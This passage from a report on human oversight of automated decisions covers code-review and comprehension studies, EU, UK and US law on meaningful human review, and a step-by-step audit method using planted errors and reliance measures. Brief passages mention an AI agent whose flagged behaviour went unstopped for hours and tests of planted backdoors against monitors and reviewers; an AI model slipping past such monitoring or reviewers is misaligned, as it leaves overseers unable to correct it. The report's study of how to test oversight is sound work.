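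A more recent American survey, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), covers 1,106 employed adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. Across the tasks for which they used AI, they kept 66 percent of outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, including 6 percent that they didn't change at all. Unlike the earlier 66 percent, this figure measures editing, not checking. A worker can verify every number in a report and find nothing to change, and some of the doctors who received flawed message drafts edited them but left the error in.

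### Where reviewers look

Programmers say they are stricter with code from an AI than with code from a person. Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners matching questions about both in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). Sixty-one percent said they require more evidence before approving an AI's pull request. If some uncertainty remained, 44 percent said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19 percent for a person's.

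What people do may differ from what they say. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically clear effect on their decisions, but the complexity of the code did, and developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

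Eye tracking can show whether a label changes how people read, even when it doesn't change their decision. It records fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) count a pause as a fixation if it lasts more than 200 milliseconds. They treat short saccades as a sign of close, line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming.

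In one study, 32 practitioners reviewed four short Python files written entirely by people. Labels attributed some passages to an AI tool, and each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others. Any difference in how participants read the same passage therefore came from the label, not the code.

Participants looked at code for longer when it was labelled as AI-written. The label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, for a complicated 25-line passage. It made little difference for short, simple passages. The length of the saccades, the eye's quick jumps between points, did not change. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on code they believed an AI had written, but did not review it more thoroughly.

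This conflicts with what participants said in interviews, in both directions. Many said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Twenty of the 32 said they had not changed their approach, but they still tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. One test manager trusted AI code more than human code and claimed to pay it little attention unless there was time to spare, but spent longer on the files that contained it.

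The conclusion about thoroughness is less certain than the finding about time. When someone reads a passage twice, their eyes make jumps of the same length both times, but they have read it more thoroughly in the ordinary sense. The label also highlighted the passage and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some going back and forth to check whether the code did what the prompt asked. Part of the extra time may therefore be due to this additional information rather than to suspicion of AI.

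Fixation time is also an ambiguous sign of what a reviewer is thinking. Khojah and colleagues cite one study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more faults, and another in which more readable code needed less fixation time. A long look can therefore mean careful checking or confusion, and an expert may recognise a mistake at a glance. Looking away from the code can also be part of the check. In an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch shifted their gaze from the code to its tests.

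Eye tracking is most conclusive when a reviewer's eyes never rest on a line, because the reviewer has almost certainly not read it. A reviewer who does look at a line may still not understand it.

### Testing what people understood

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested understanding directly. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, and they could accept or reject its edits. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of it themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code.

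| Question about the student's own code | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which of these names does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users recognised their own code little more often than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two snippets. That matters little for review, because a reviewer normally has the code on the screen. The third question is closer to a reviewer's task, because the students could see the snippet. Agent users were still much worse at explaining it, but they were just as good at predicting the effect of a change, which is arguably a reviewer's most important task. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these prediction questions may have been too easy, or that working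 with an agent teaches people how a website behaves but not how its code works.

In a second task, all the students had to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. Students who had used the agent started with better code but did not do significantly better than the others. Those who had scored higher on the comprehension questions tended to do better.

The six students who at least once accepted edits just by sending the next prompt scored 62 percent on average for understanding, compared with 78 percent for the seven who accepted edits file by file. The groups were small, and the second had also done better on a quiz before the task, so accepting edits file by file may not have caused the difference. Even the second group scored lower than the average chatbot user.

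The experiment shows that people learn less about code by reviewing it than by writing it. Nobody asked the students to look for mistakes, so it doesn't show how much understanding a reviewer needs to catch one. The students also had little reason to study the code. Some said they felt no need to review the changes because they could see the website working.

Agent users recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent. Across the study, students' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their scores.

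### Three months of reviewing a teaching AI

The eye-tracking and comprehension sessions each took an hour or two, which is too short to show what reviewing is like as a job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a German university's statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students could work on exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each week, every tutor read at least five anonymised conversations between students and the assistant and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

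The tutors found the workload manageable, but described the job as boring, tiring and "like a chore", even at five conversations a week. Reviewing can therefore be tedious without the volumes that content moderators face. The tutors were also unsure what they were supposed to want from the assistant. One saw the same thing as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another.

The tutors' greatest concern was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to establish its quality before letting it affect students. The researchers used it only once, in the ninth week, to revise the assistant's instructions. Until then the tutors could read and understand every conversation but could not change the assistant's behaviour, so their work fell short of actual review.

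The researchers redesigned the tutors' software in the same week so that tutors could filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other and send messages to students. Tutors valued the filter because it let them choose more stimulating chats, and sharing gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery, but doubts about their impact persisted. The study had too few tutors and too many changes at once to show which change helped. If reviewers choose the interesting conversations, mistakes in the dull ones may also go unread, which Faas and colleagues did not measure.

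### Which evidence answers which question

Programmers say in surveys that they demand more of AI code, and eye tracking shows that they look at it for longer, but in Singh's experiment an AI label did not clearly change what they accepted. These findings are compatible, because reviewers can spend longer on code and still make the same decision. A company that wants to know whether labelling AI code improves review should therefore look at which changes its reviewers accept, and give their stated intentions the least weight.

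The conflict over understanding is partly about how to interpret a correlation. If every student overestimated their score by 20 points, their self-ratings would correlate perfectly with their scores but all be wrong. So self-ratings may help a manager find the reviewers who understand least, but only a test can show whether anyone understands enough. The ratings may also become less reliable with experience. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on a 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, reports that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

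People's own accounts are most useful for explaining why they act as they do. Eye tracking could not have shown that a programmer stopped reading because of a deadline, or that tutors thought their feedback had no effect. Admissions of carelessness are also more credible than claims of care, since few people gain by admitting that they approve prompts by default. In that group of respondents, the true share who approve by default is probably at least the 21 percent who said so, and the share who read requests carefully is probably at most the 48 percent who said they did.

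Khojah and colleagues put faults into their files but deliberately did not count how many of them the participants found, so their study can't show whether the extra time spent on labelled code helped anyone catch more. Combining the methods on a single planted error would show why a reviewer approved it. A reviewer who never looked at the faulty line may need fewer items to review or a clearer screen, while one who looked but couldn't explain the fault needs training or simpler code. If the reviewer understood the fault and approved the change anyway, the problem is more likely to be pressure from a deadline, a target or a manager.

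## What the law asks of a human reviewer

In the EU, a lender has extra legal duties if it lets software alone decide who gets a loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant consents, but applicants can generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

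A lender can therefore gain by claiming that a person decides. With 100,000 applications a year, studying each for ten minutes would take employees about 16,700 hours, while clicking "confirm" after five seconds would take about 140. Either way, a person formally decides every application. State laws that require a doctor to review insurance denials, and the EU's ban on fully automated content appeals, create the same incentive.

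The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data protection authorities, warn that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats these conditions and the guidelines' advice to record how far, and at what stage, a person takes part.

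To prove compliance, an organisation needs a recorded assessment, a reviewer with the authority to change the decision, and some sign that the reviewer looked at the data. It does not need to show that reviewers catch mistakes. In the Uber drivers' case, the Dutch court asked what the employees had contributed, not how often they were right. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined "meaningful".

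### When a score is the decision

Two companies can also split a decision so that neither seems to automate it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan, and banks use this score when deciding whether to lend. A lender turned down an applicant, known in court as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that its customers made the decisions.

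The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be "a risk of circumventing Article 22", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The lender could say that its employee made the decision, and the credit agency could say that it had only prepared the decision, so an applicant would have no right to an explanation from the one company that knew how the score worked.

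Under the ruling, the score's influence matters more than the reviewer's signature, but influence is hard to prove. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its employees would have refused 90 of them without seeing the score, the score changed few decisions, but if they would have refused only 40, it changed more than half. To find out which is true, someone has to show employees similar files with different scores, or find an accident like the faulty scores in Allegheny County.

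Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that organisations start by presuming that the system decides by itself, and design their oversight accordingly. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used for hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. As Baum and Laux explain, lawyers often read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring that no decision take effect without a person's involvement. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires a person who is prepared and able to correct the system. The table follows the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, and its last column gives the evidence that would fit each requirement.

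| Paragraph | Requirement | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Measured result |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | Measured result |
| 3 | Oversight measures suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | Document |
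| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Test of overseers |
| 4(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | Training record or test |
| 4(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Test of overseers |
| 4(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power |
| 4(e) | They can stop the system safely | Power |
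| 5 | For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, nobody acts on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it | Record of both checks |

Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", but not what they must do with each output. An overseer with all these abilities may still approve every output unread. Only paragraph 5 requires people to check individual results, and it requires two people to do so. If each independently rejected 60 percent of false matches, 16 percent would get past both, but if the second copied the first, 40 percent would. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

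Article 14 names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU law to name a psychological bias. They found little in its drafting history to explain why it names this bias and no other. They fear that providers will only add a notice telling overseers that the bias exists. Doctors in Pakistan followed flawed advice even after a 20-hour AI course, which is a reason to doubt that a notice would be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, providers must take measures that make the bias less likely.

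Such a duty could also lead a provider to protect itself by making its software present sound recommendations as doubtful. Overseers would then reject more of them, which would harm the organisation using the software and the people it makes decisions about.

### Provider and deployer

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise, according to the German engineering association VDE.

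The division of duties between provider and deployer does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload, deadlines and targets, and Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have to address the causes they control. Otherwise, an employer could give its staff only ten seconds a case, leaving them little time to use the provider's warning and override button, however well designed.

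Proving a breach would be difficult. One bad approval rarely shows that a reviewer was biased, since a careful reviewer can make the same mistake, and re-enacting the work as an experiment is expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had learnt about automation bias and check the timing of their decisions for signs of inattention.

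In some cases an expert also needs to know what the right decision was. Suppose a provider promises that its hiring software will invite women to interview at a rate at least 80 percent of that for men. If it invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. An overseer might still accept the result because the difference is one person, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on such thresholds. Nobody can calculate how many unfair outputs the overseer caught without first settling what counts as unfair.

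A claim about human involvement can keep a system outside Article 14. Article 6(3) exempts certain systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including some that only check a completed human assessment and are not meant to replace or influence it "without proper human review". Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and no authority checks that judgment before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system whatever its provider intended.

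Meeting the AI Act's requirements does not settle whether a decision counts as automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA judgment, a decision can still count as automated even if the overseer has received every warning and has full authority to change it.

### The new dates

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Article 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but did not change its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

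Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every later copy of the same model. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could be sold to new private employers in 2031 without ever meeting Article 14, so providers have a reason to launch early and change little. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

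The same regulation weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, and they can document those measures without showing that staff learnt from them.

### Standards, checklists and tests

A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standard for human oversight will therefore largely determine what counts as proof of compliance. The draft has a clause on "Testing for automation bias", according to the contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by DIN, Germany's standards body. Other clauses cover reaction times, overloaded overseers, cases where nobody could intervene in time, and ways to keep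 the two reviewers of a biometric match independent. The clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it start on the same page as the next topic, so neither can be very detailed.

The public consultation on the draft oversight standard ran until 7 October 2026, DIN reports. A related standard on quality management failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The final vote on that standard closed in June 2026, about four months after its first consultation, but CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) still lists it as not harmonised. At the same pace, the vote on the oversight standard would close in early 2027, leaving most of a year before Article 14 first applies.

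Article 26 lists the qualities an overseer needs and the Act provides for fines, so McClune (2026) goes too far in *AI's human in the loop means you* by complaining that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how anyone will enforce the duty. But no rule yet specifies how much training is enough or what share of errors an overseer may miss.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to assess compliance. An auditor could use a checklist covering, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. Checklists are cheap, but ineffective oversight can pass them. Tests require specialists, may not carry over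 to another workplace, and may need repeating when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. Testing only in those cases would miss reviewers who satisfy every item but catch few errors, so a regulator would also need to test some organisations with perfect checklists.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends tracking error detection and overrides, limiting each operator's workload per shift, and regularly introducing artificial anomalies to measure how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also recommends letting operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. But it sets no minimum detection rate, so an institution could meet the recommendation to measure detection even if its operators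 caught 14 percent of errors. The EDPS says the checklist is not a formal test of compliance.

### Britain, California and New York

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act allows most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as a right to human intervention, and keeps stricter limits for those based on sensitive data such as health records. It also lets a minister specify by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. A future government could therefore declare that a light check is enough without any evidence that it works.

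Earlier AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) comes closer to requiring evidence of what reviewers do. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. EPIC, an American privacy group, criticises the ICO's newer draft guidance on automated decisions for covering "an extremely narrow area". Much of that narrowness comes from the legal test, which excludes any decision with meaningful human involvement.

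California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Businesses already using it for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people and usually let them opt out. A business avoids these duties if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions are close to what this report calls actual review, though a reviewer can meet them all and still miss most errors. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision. The regulator dropped that part, so California has no equivalent of the SCHUFA ruling.

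New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish an annual bias audit of certain hiring software. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

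A recruiter who uses a software score to reject candidates can be covered by some of these laws and not others. The table shows whether each would probably apply.

| Use of the score | GDPR Article 22 | UK | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below a cut-off without opening their files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads each file and sometimes disagrees, but gives the score the most weight | Arguable after SCHUFA | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
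| Reads each file and gives an interview more weight than the score | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No |

An employer can avoid New York's test, though it looks the most precise, by adjusting the weights it gives each criterion. If the interview counts for 35 percent, the software's score for 34 and the CV for 31, the score is not the heaviest criterion. But it will still largely determine the ranking if interviewers give nearly everyone seven or eight out of ten while the software's scores range from two to nine.

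*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that of 391 employers, 18 had published a bias audit and 13 had posted the required notice. The researchers could not conclude that the rest had broken the law, because an employer that decides its recruiters have enough discretion need not publish anything. A published audit measures how the tool treats different groups, but not whether recruiters correct it.

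### Does a duty to review legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required meaningful human input. Green argued that people generally cannot do the job these policies give them. He also argued that the promise of oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

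Experiments support Green's first claim for many tasks, but not all. The child-abuse screeners in Allegheny County, for example, resisted faulty scores. There is less evidence that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. The students at ETH Zurich chose a statistical model more often when they could adjust its estimates, which suggests how this might happen. To show that it happens in government, researchers would have to compare what agencies adopt with and without an oversight rule.

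Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, even if the operator had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the technology and its makers. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The blame had some basis, because the driver was watching television, but Uber had designed a job that depended on hours of unbroken attention.

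The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. This removes one way to blame the overseer, though an employer can still discipline the person who clicked "approve". The EDPS checklist recommends that organisations look for the underlying causes of failures instead of a scapegoat.

*Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, defends human oversight because people can reduce errors and bias, bring empathy and context to a decision, and, unlike machines, be held accountable, but it finds that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice. Elish's objection applies most strongly to the accountability argument. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, proposes that the law require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just a reviewer's presence. It also proposes that reviewers regularly practise without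 the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes with the evidence.

Like these proposals, Green's remedy calls for evidence that human review works. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises the remedy, "institutional oversight", as requiring an agency to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it to democratic review and approval. Green would also have agencies show that their planned form of human oversight works before they rely on it. The two sides differ on what should follow if it doesn't. Those who want a better-specified duty would retrain the reviewers, redesign the screen or reduce the workload, whereas Green's approach would also let the public refuse the system altogether.

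## How to measure whether review is real

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, though no law yet sets a minimum. An auditor can do this in seven steps, starting with the one that takes the least work.

Suppose an insurer's software recommends whether to pay each of 20,000 travel claims a month. A team with 800 hours a month confirms or reverses each recommendation, and its decision stands unless the claimant appeals. All the figures in this example are invented.

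### Step 1: Write down what reviewers can see and change

The auditor first records what appears on the reviewer's screen, what the reviewer may change and when the decision takes effect. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this, which also covers when to escalate a case and how the monitoring tools might fail. They tried it on four uses of AI and, in the hiring case, found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the oversight to the other.

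The insurer's reviewers see the claim form, the recommendation and a short summary, and can open the receipts with one click. They can reverse a recommendation but can't ask the claimant for a missing document, and decisions go out at midnight. If a claim needs a document that nobody has requested, even a careful reviewer may get it wrong.

Powers that exist on paper may not work in practice, so the auditor should test them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends drills that measure how long it takes to halt a system. Starting a review quickly is not enough if the intervention comes late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but two and a half more hours passed before anyone stopped the run.

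### Step 2: Calculate the time available

The team's 800 hours come to 48,000 minutes, which allows 2.4 minutes for each claim if reviewers do nothing else. To find out how long a proper check takes, the auditor asks experienced reviewers to check a few dozen claims without hurrying. If they need six minutes each, the team can properly check at most 8,000 claims a month, or 40 percent of the total.

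This calculation can prove that the team isn't checking everything properly, but not that it is, because people with ten minutes for each claim may still click "approve" after five seconds. Logged handling times help, but the auditor should look at their distribution, because a team that spent 5.9 minutes on each of 8,000 claims and four seconds on each of the rest would also average 2.4 minutes.

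A team that copes in a normal month may not cope with a surge. Pistillo and colleagues report that staff at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week of AI agents' work. At that rate, 5,000 flags from a single incident would take almost two years to clear, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers.

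### Step 3: Log whether reviewers open the evidence

Suppose the software's log shows that reviewers opened the receipts before deciding 14,000 of the 20,000 claims. The other 6,000 decisions are worth checking, although reviewers can decide some claims from the form alone, such as one for a trip that ended before the policy began.

A reviewer can open a receipt without reading or understanding it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing understanding with something like an oral exam. People responsible for AI research would explain their work to independent auditors without help from AI, even if AI had done most of it. An auditor could similarly stop the insurer's reviewers just after they approve a claim and ask why it qualifies.

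A few such interviews can reveal a widespread problem. If reviewers couldn't explain a quarter of their approvals, 17 interviews about randomly chosen approvals would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one they couldn't explain (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If they couldn't explain 5 percent, the chance would be only 58 percent.

### Step 4: Plant errors

The auditor now adds claims to the ordinary queue, each with a known answer and a wrong recommendation. Some can be invented, and others can repeat past mistakes. For past cases, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends first determining the right answer with enough time and resources, then seeing what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

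Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted items. Pistillo and colleagues add that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside those of real patients. They want AI companies to publish the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. Companies have tested the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

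Suppose the insurer plants 100 errors in a month and its reviewers catch 62. Their true detection rate is probably between 52 and 71 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). If 1 percent of the software's real recommendations are wrong, it makes 200 real errors a month. Reviewers who miss 38 percent of those let 76 through, or between 58 and 96 across the confidence interval.

That estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Suppose reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted errors in amounts, but only 17 of 50 planted errors in applying the policy's rules. If 80 percent of real errors are of the second type, reviewers catch only about 45 percent of real errors and miss about 110 a month. The insurer should therefore report the detection rate for each type of error, and weight the rates by how common each type is among real errors.

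Planted errors also make the log from step 3 more useful. If reviewers had opened the receipts for 14 of the 38 errors they missed, training might help with those 14. Missing the other 24 without opening the receipts would suggest that reviewers need more time or a stronger reason to look.

### How many planted errors are enough

The number of planted errors, *n*, depends on the expected detection rate, *p*, and the margin of error the auditor will accept, *m*:

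*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

With an expected rate of 62 percent, a margin of ten percentage points requires about 91 planted errors, and a margin of five points requires about 362. An auditor who can't estimate the rate can use 50 percent, which gives the largest *n*.

Showing that review has improved takes many more planted errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 62 to 72 percent, the insurer would need about 340 before the change and 340 after it.

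A hundred planted errors are also too few to rank individuals. If five reviewers each see 20 of them, one who catches 12 has a detection rate between 39 and 78 percent. The formula also assumes that each planted error is independent evidence. If a few reviewers handle most of them, the result depends heavily on those people and is less certain than the formula indicates.

### Step 5: Judge a random sample again

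Measuring how often the software is wrong requires a random sample of claims, because planted errors cannot show this. Somebody has to judge the sample without knowing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, since either could sway them. The sample also shows how many wrong decisions remain after review. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the ICO, the British information regulator, tells organisations to document the sampling method, the sample size and the error rate they will tolerate.

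When the software is rarely wrong, the second judge's mistakes can account for most of the errors counted. If second judges wrongly fault 2 percent of correct recommendations, software that is wrong 1 percent of the time will seem to be wrong about 3 percent of the time. A third person with more time and all the evidence should therefore settle each disagreement.

By the same formula, estimating a 1 percent error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 claims. Checking them at six minutes each would take 150 hours, nearly a fifth of the team's month, so the insurer might spread the work over a year. If the sample contains 15 wrong recommendations, the software's error rate is probably between 0.6 and 1.6 percent, or about 120 to 330 real errors a month. The original reviewers would have missed about six of the 15. These numbers are far too small to calculate a detection rate,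 so the insurer needs planted errors as well.

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that the unchecked items have none. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time AI saves, applies a standard statistical rule to AI drafts. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below *q*, an auditor needs to check about 3/*q* items and find no errors. That means checking about 300 claims for a rate below 1 in 100, and about 3,000 for a rate below 1 in 1,000.

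### Step 6: Measure how much the advice changes decisions

A reviewer who agrees with the software may have reached the same answer independently or just followed its recommendation. One way to find out is to hide the recommendation for a random sample of claims. Suppose that, among claims the software would refuse, reviewers refuse 95 percent when they see its recommendation but only 70 percent when they don't. Then showing the recommendation changes the outcome from payment to refusal for at least 25 of every 100 such claims. The SCHUFA ruling calls for this kind of evidence.

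It doesn't show whether the advice improved decisions. Finding that out requires the blind judging in step 5. Hiding good advice may also harm some claimants. The insurer can avoid this by hiding the recommendations only from an extra reviewer, whose answers don't affect the claims.

The other way is to have reviewers record their own judgement, show them the recommendation and then let them decide. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use this method to define two measures:

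correct switches = cases where the reviewer gave up a wrong answer for correct advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice correct

correct refusals = cases where the reviewer kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

The paper calls these measures "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". Both leave out cases where the reviewer's first answer matched the AI's advice, because nobody can tell whether the reviewer then relied on the AI.

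Suppose the insurer records first answers on 1,000 claims with correct recommendations and on another 100 planted errors.

| Software's recommendation | Reviewer's first answer | Claims | Final decision right |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | Right | 900 | 900 |
| Correct | Wrong | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong (planted) | Right | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong (planted) | Wrong | 20 | 2 |

The rate of correct switches is 80 percent (80 of 100) and the rate of correct refusals is 75 percent (60 of 80). Reviewers again caught 62 of the 100 planted errors, but the auditor can now see how they missed the other 38. In 20 cases they started with the right answer and gave it up, so they may need more confidence or a clearer mandate to disagree. They would have got the other 18 wrong even without advice, so they may need more knowledge or better evidence. This measurement needs planted errors because 1,000 ordinary claims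 would include only about ten wrong recommendations.

How often people accept correct advice means little without knowing how often they reject wrong advice, and vice versa. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, people gave up wrong answers for correct advice 30 percent of the time and right answers for wrong advice 28 percent of the time. These similar rates show that people were reluctant to switch whether or not the advice was correct, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72 percent of cases in which people kept their right answers as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to correct advice 39 percent of the time and to wrong advice 31 percent of the time, which suggests a little discernment.

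*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two simpler measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Neither shows whether the advice was right, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies. Combined scores can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, so the explanations did not help them catch errors.

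Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that following wrong advice can be reasonable, as it was at first for the doctors in the heart-sound experiment. At the rates in the table, the insurer's reviewers would at first disagree with the software on 2,140 claims a month, and the software would be right on 1,980 of them (93 percent).

Guo and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of loss. One comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and the other from failing to tell when its judgement is better than one's own. After those 2,140 disagreements, reviewers would override the software 516 times. The software was wrong in only 160 of those cases, so even a reviewer who could identify every error but had to make 516 overrides would reverse 356 correct recommendations. The insurer's larger problem is therefore that its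 reviewers override too often.

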